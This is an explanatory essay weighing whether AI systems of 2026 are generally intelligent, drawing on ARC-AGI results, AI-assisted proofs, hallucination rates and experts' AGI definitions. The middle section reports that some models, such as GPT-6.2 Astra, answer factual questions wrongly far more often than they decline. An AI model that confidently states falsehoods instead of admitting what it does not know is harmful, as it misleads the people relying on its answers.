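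A system that does well on one test of novelty may do poorly on another. In ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, a system sees still pictures and has to find the rule that connects them. ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 84 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 72 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 82 percent on the first but less than 3 percent on the second. The harness may account for some of that gap. Even so, "the AI of 2026" covers systems with very different abilities, and anyone who claims that AI is general has to specify which system they mean.

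ARC Prize said when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike much of life. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the test a "lowest common denominator" of the novelty, ambiguity and planning in real tasks. A system that fails it probably lacks something important, but passing doesn't rule out other gaps. ARC Prize is developing a fourth version, planned for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

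### Two famous problems in mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed.

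These results weaken one argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues. They said of earlier AI proofs that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the models had mostly recombined existing techniques. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. Mathematicians had also tried for more than a century to solve it by recombining existing techniques, so a system that succeeds that way is still doing something they could not.

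The proofs also come close to the highest of the three levels that Chen and colleagues described, at least in mathematics. In February, Chen and colleagues had not claimed that models had reached that level.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that an internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and that GPT-6 Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI disputes this. If he is right, the proof is still a remarkable piece of reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that AI can find a new approach by itself. The Riemann proof involved a human mathematician throughout.

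In both cases, people had also chosen the problem, so the 2026 proofs do not meet the condition that Demis Hassabis set at Davos in January. He said that AI would have to come up with its own breakthrough conjectures to match human intelligence, and that this was "much harder" than proving existing ones.

### Guessing, and tasks that nobody can check

Systems that can prove famous theorems still make mistakes that a sensible person would avoid. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining when they don't have the right one. Its November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59 percent at maximum effort. If the model got 80 out of 100 questions right, it would answer about 12 of the other 20 wrongly and decline to answer 8.

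Critics complain that language models confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and state them confidently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi answers on Daily Nous that the mistakes are of a different kind, because a model picks the wrong statistical match. Another reader says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly the limits of their knowledge, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable.

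The professor's ability matters because someone who knows what they don't know can look it up or ask for help. But the rates vary widely. In October, Artificial Analysis found rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Frequent guessing is therefore a fault of particular models and isn't inevitable in language models. It is a good reason not to trust a model with certain jobs, but it is no reason to deny that the model is intelligent, just as we wouldn't deny that an overconfident expert is intelligent.

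AI is also uneven more broadly, doing better on tasks that a computer can check than on tasks that it can't. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two. One likely cause is that developers can, as LeCun noted, train models on proofs without asking people to rate every answer. They can't do this for a plan to improve a school, because the results take years and people disagree about which results are good.

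Marcus expected GPT-6 Astra to follow the same pattern, performing best where answers can be verified and having many problems in open-ended work. The scores the AGI Society collected loosely fit this. Astra got 97.6 percent on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These figures are only suggestive, because a low score can mean that a test is hard for people too.

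This unevenness fits the "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, but may not last. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a gap can close quickly when developers find a way to work on it, but ARC-AGI-3 is itself a test that a computer can score.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. They find this hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But Kapoor and his co-authors argue that how fast AI has effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. If so, a very capable system could have small economic effects for years.

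### The announcements of September 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both companies benefit if people believe this. The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, observed that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test.

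The society therefore assessed Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed, while noting that none is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Other tests require a body. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. The society found evidence of ability in several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others.

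The comparison includes a list of ten tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who count success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. An educated person can do several of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of a new video game within hours. Another task is turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Astra's work on ARC-AGI-3 and the Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence of ability at the video game and proof tasks, respectively.

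However, three of the ten tasks are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. A system that did the other seven but none of these would fail, as would almost everyone alive. The list is therefore a poor test of whether AI has the general intelligence of an ordinary person, though it reasonably tests whether AI can match the best of humanity.

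Hassabis also sets a high standard. In January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, which he defined as having all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. The missing abilities he listed included learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50 percent.

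Hassabis sounded more excited later in the year, at Google's I/O conference. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he called AGI possible within five years. That is compatible with his earlier estimate of even odds by the end of the decade, so his tone had changed more than his forecast. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called the current models AGI, but he thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

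### Which disagreements are about facts

We can often tell whether a disagreement is about facts by imagining that both sides have a complete record of what a system can do. If they would still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, they mean different things by "generally intelligent" or have different theories of what intelligence is.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could settle it |
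|---|---|---|
| Must a system match one competent person, or the best people in every field? | Definition | Saying which standard is in use |
| Does controlling a body count as a cognitive task? | Definition | Saying whether physical tasks are included |
| Could something behave intelligently in every way and still only imitate intelligence? | Theory of mind | A philosophical argument, not more test scores |
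| Will success on games and proofs carry over to open-ended work? | Fact | Long trials on real work, with people doing the same work for comparison |
| Can a system keep improving at a job over months? | Fact | Tests that compare it with a copy that has no memory of the work |
| Can AI find important new questions by itself? | Fact, once people agree on what is important | A record of its conjectures and what came of them |

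Chen and colleagues and Hassabis disagreed about whether AGI had arrived mostly because they defined it differently. Chen and colleagues ask whether a model has the breadth and depth of an individual human, while Hassabis requires a set of abilities that no individual has ever had in full. They could therefore agree on every fact about the models of early 2026 and still disagree about whether those models were AGI. But Hassabis's claim that more breakthroughs are needed is a prediction about what current methods can achieve.

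No test result could refute Feser's objection. If a future system ran a hospital well for ten years, he could still say that it did not understand medicine. That success would refute Marcus's doubts, however, because he predicts that such systems will fail at this kind of work.
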